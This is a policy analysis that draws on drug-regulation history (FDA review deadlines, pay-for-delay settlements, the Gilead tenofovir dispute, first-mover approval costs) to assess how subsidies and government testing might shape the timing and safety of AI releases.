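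The voucher programme for rare childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024. Congress restored it on 3 February 2026, and the FDA can now award vouchers until 30 September 2029, according to McGuireWoods' *Will Congress ‘Give Kids a Chance’ by Resurrecting FDA's Rare Pediatric PRV*. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026) reports that the agency has since awarded a voucher for a drug it approved after the lapse. The drug's developer therefore finished the work without being sure of a reward. As with the tax relief for equipment, a programme that ends in 2029 will mostly reward projects already under way, because a new drug usually takes much longer to develop than the time available.

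Supporters can point to 63 of these vouchers for drugs against 47 rare diseases (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*, 2026). That total doesn't show how many of the drugs would have been developed without the programme, or when. The new law requires the GAO to study the programme's effectiveness again (Akin, *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, 2026).

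The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 shows how firms can take advantage of a subsidy's definition of what qualifies. The Act offers tax credits and a period of exclusivity for drugs against rare diseases. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, found that in most of these markets it caused a one-time increase in the number of drugs but did not raise the ongoing rate of new ones. Firms also developed drugs for "new" rare diseases that were subdivisions of diseases doctors had long recognised. If a government paid for each AI system that passed a test, a developer might similarly divide one system into several products.

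### Reviewers with a deadline

A government can also speed up official reviews by hiring more reviewers and setting them deadlines. Since 1992 American drug firms have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to finish most reviews by a deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was originally 12 months and later became ten. For priority drugs it is six months. The FDA risks losing money if it is often late.

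The deadlines clearly changed when the agency made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied more than 1,000 drugs approved since 1950. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and fell to about a twelfth of its peak by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. When Congress shortened the standard review in 1997, the peak for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth.

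Whether the rush made drugs less safe is much more controversial. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.

The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce these figures and had different approval dates. An official also said that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). That is hard to reconcile with the study, which placed only about 28 percent of drugs in this group. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug reviews, rejected the idea that deadlines affect safety, saying "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*).

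Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five warnings, but he said that the FDA's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. The corrections narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result a great deal.

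The 2012 paper covered more years and found the same pattern. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had almost seven times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, though that estimate is very imprecise (95 percent confidence interval about 1.5 to 32). They had about three times the odds of receiving the strongest warnings (interval about 1.2 to 9). Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers near a deadline rush the label warnings and have less time to consult outside experts, but their evidence for this is preliminary.

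Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that the earlier paper contains errors and omits other likely causes of safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA. In their own data, they find no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. The evidence is hard for both sides to interpret because reviewers may approve drugs with easy cases early and take until the deadline on doubtful ones. The doubtful drugs could then have more problems later even if nobody had hurried.

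More recent research avoids part of that difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Those drugs are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs regulators rushed most. This makes it more plausible that hurrying does harm, although it doesn't settle the argument about the FDA's legal deadlines.

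These deadlines applied to the reviewer, so the closest AI equivalent is a government testing body that promises developers a result within a fixed time. A penalty for late results could make the testers stop looking before they had found a flaw. If a payment to the developer also depended on releasing by a certain date, neither the testers nor the developer would gain by asking for more time.

### Paying a rival to stay out

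The clearest evidence that a payment can delay a product comes from settlements between drug firms. A generic maker that wants to sell a copy of a drug before its patent expires can challenge the patent. The brand-name firm usually sues, and the two often settle by agreeing on a date when the copy can go on sale. In some settlements, the brand-name firm also paid the generic maker.

A brand-name drug maker and a generic maker can both gain from delaying the generic. Suppose the brand-name drug earns 100 a year without competition. Once the generic arrives, the brand-name drug earns 40 a year and the generic earns 20. A year's delay is worth 60 to the brand-name firm and costs the generic maker 20, so both gain if the brand-name firm pays the generic maker more than 20 but less than 60 to wait a year. Patients and insurers lose because they keep paying the higher price.

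In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that settlements with a payment kept copies off the market for almost 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one, at a cost to consumers of $3.5 billion a year. The payments may not explain the whole difference, because firms chose which settlements would include one, and a brand-name firm with a valuable drug and a weak patent had the most reason to offer it. But the payments probably caused some of the delay, since a firm is unlikely to pay its opponent in a lawsuit without getting something in return.

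One of these deals reached the Supreme Court. In 2006 Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, settled with Actavis, which already had FDA approval for a copy. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for other services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the court ruled 5–3 that a large, unexplained payment can violate antitrust law, even if the copy arrives before the patent expires. It declined to make all such payments automatically illegal, so judges have to weigh each one. The number of deals fell sharply after the ruling, while generic makers kept applying to enter the market at about the same rate.

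The AndroGel case is relevant to safety subsidies mainly because the product was ready and officially approved, yet money and the risk of losing the lawsuit kept it off the market for years. A government could in principle pay an AI developer to delay a release in the same way.

The price would be the difficult part for a government. Solvay could pay Actavis out of the profits that the delay protected, but a government would have to pay out of taxes for a benefit that nobody can measure well. Solvay also had few competitors, because its patent and the approval process kept most other firms out. If a government paid one AI developer to wait, another could release a similar system the next day.

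Who gains from a delay also depends on who pays for it. Solvay wanted the delay for its own benefit and had no interest in whether the copy was safe. If a leading AI developer paid a smaller one to postpone its release and both called it a safety measure, the *Actavis* ruling would give a court good reason to look closely at what the payment was for.

### Holding back a better drug

A firm may delay a product even when no one pays it to, if the product would mostly replace one it already sells. Patients have accused Gilead, the leading maker of HIV drugs, of doing this. In 2001, Gilead started selling a drug based on TDF, a form of tenofovir. It stopped developing a newer form, TAF, in 2004 and later resumed. TAF reached the market in 2015, about two years before generic competition for TDF began in the United States. TAF is easier on the kidneys and bones. The patients say Gilead knew this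 early and shelved TAF so that it could earn as much as possible from TDF before moving customers to a product with newer patents.

Gilead denies this. It says that it stopped work on TAF because early results didn't show a large enough advantage over TDF to justify continuing, and that it resumed when the medical case was stronger. Both accounts fit the dates, so the dates alone can't establish what the company knew or why it acted.

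In January 2024 a California appeals court let about 24,000 patients continue with a negligence claim against Gilead, although they didn't argue that TDF was defective. It rejected their claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed information about TAF. The California Supreme Court agreed in May 2024 to review the case. The appeals court considered whether a firm can have a duty not to hold back a safer alternative, and it didn't establish why Gilead had stopped developing TAF.

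An AI developer could face a similar temptation if a safer model would cost more to run and win few new customers. Waiting 11 years would be much riskier in AI, where a rival could release something better within months. But the case shows why a government shouldn't treat every delay as a sign of caution. A government that paid developers for each month they held back a new system could end up paying one to keep selling an older, less safe product.

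A legal duty to release safer products would make delay expensive, whereas most liability encourages it. The duty might also discourage developers from looking for safer designs, because a firm that never finds one can't be accused of withholding it.

### The cost of going first

Most models of AI races assume that the first firm to release has an advantage. Official testing can reduce that advantage. In 2017 Ariel Stern compared the first high-risk medical device of each new kind with the devices that followed it. The FDA took about 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer to approve the first devices. Stern calculated that such a delay could add at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a device to market.

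The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference. Approval became much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that the regulator's uncertainty about what to ask had delayed the first firm. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that the extra cost deters firms with little money, though they could have had other reasons to let others go first. Earlier studies of drugs, however, found that the first firms got faster reviews.

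If an AI subsidy depended on passing a new government test, the first developer to take the test might have to wait while the testers worked out how to run it. Its rivals would benefit from the finished procedure, so each developer would have a reason to let another go first. This would weaken the race to release systems that would otherwise come out too early, but it could also mean that nobody volunteers for a test that improves safety. The government could remove much of the disadvantage by publishing the test's requirements in advance, and if it wanted a volunteer sooner, it could pay the first developer extra for the months it lost.
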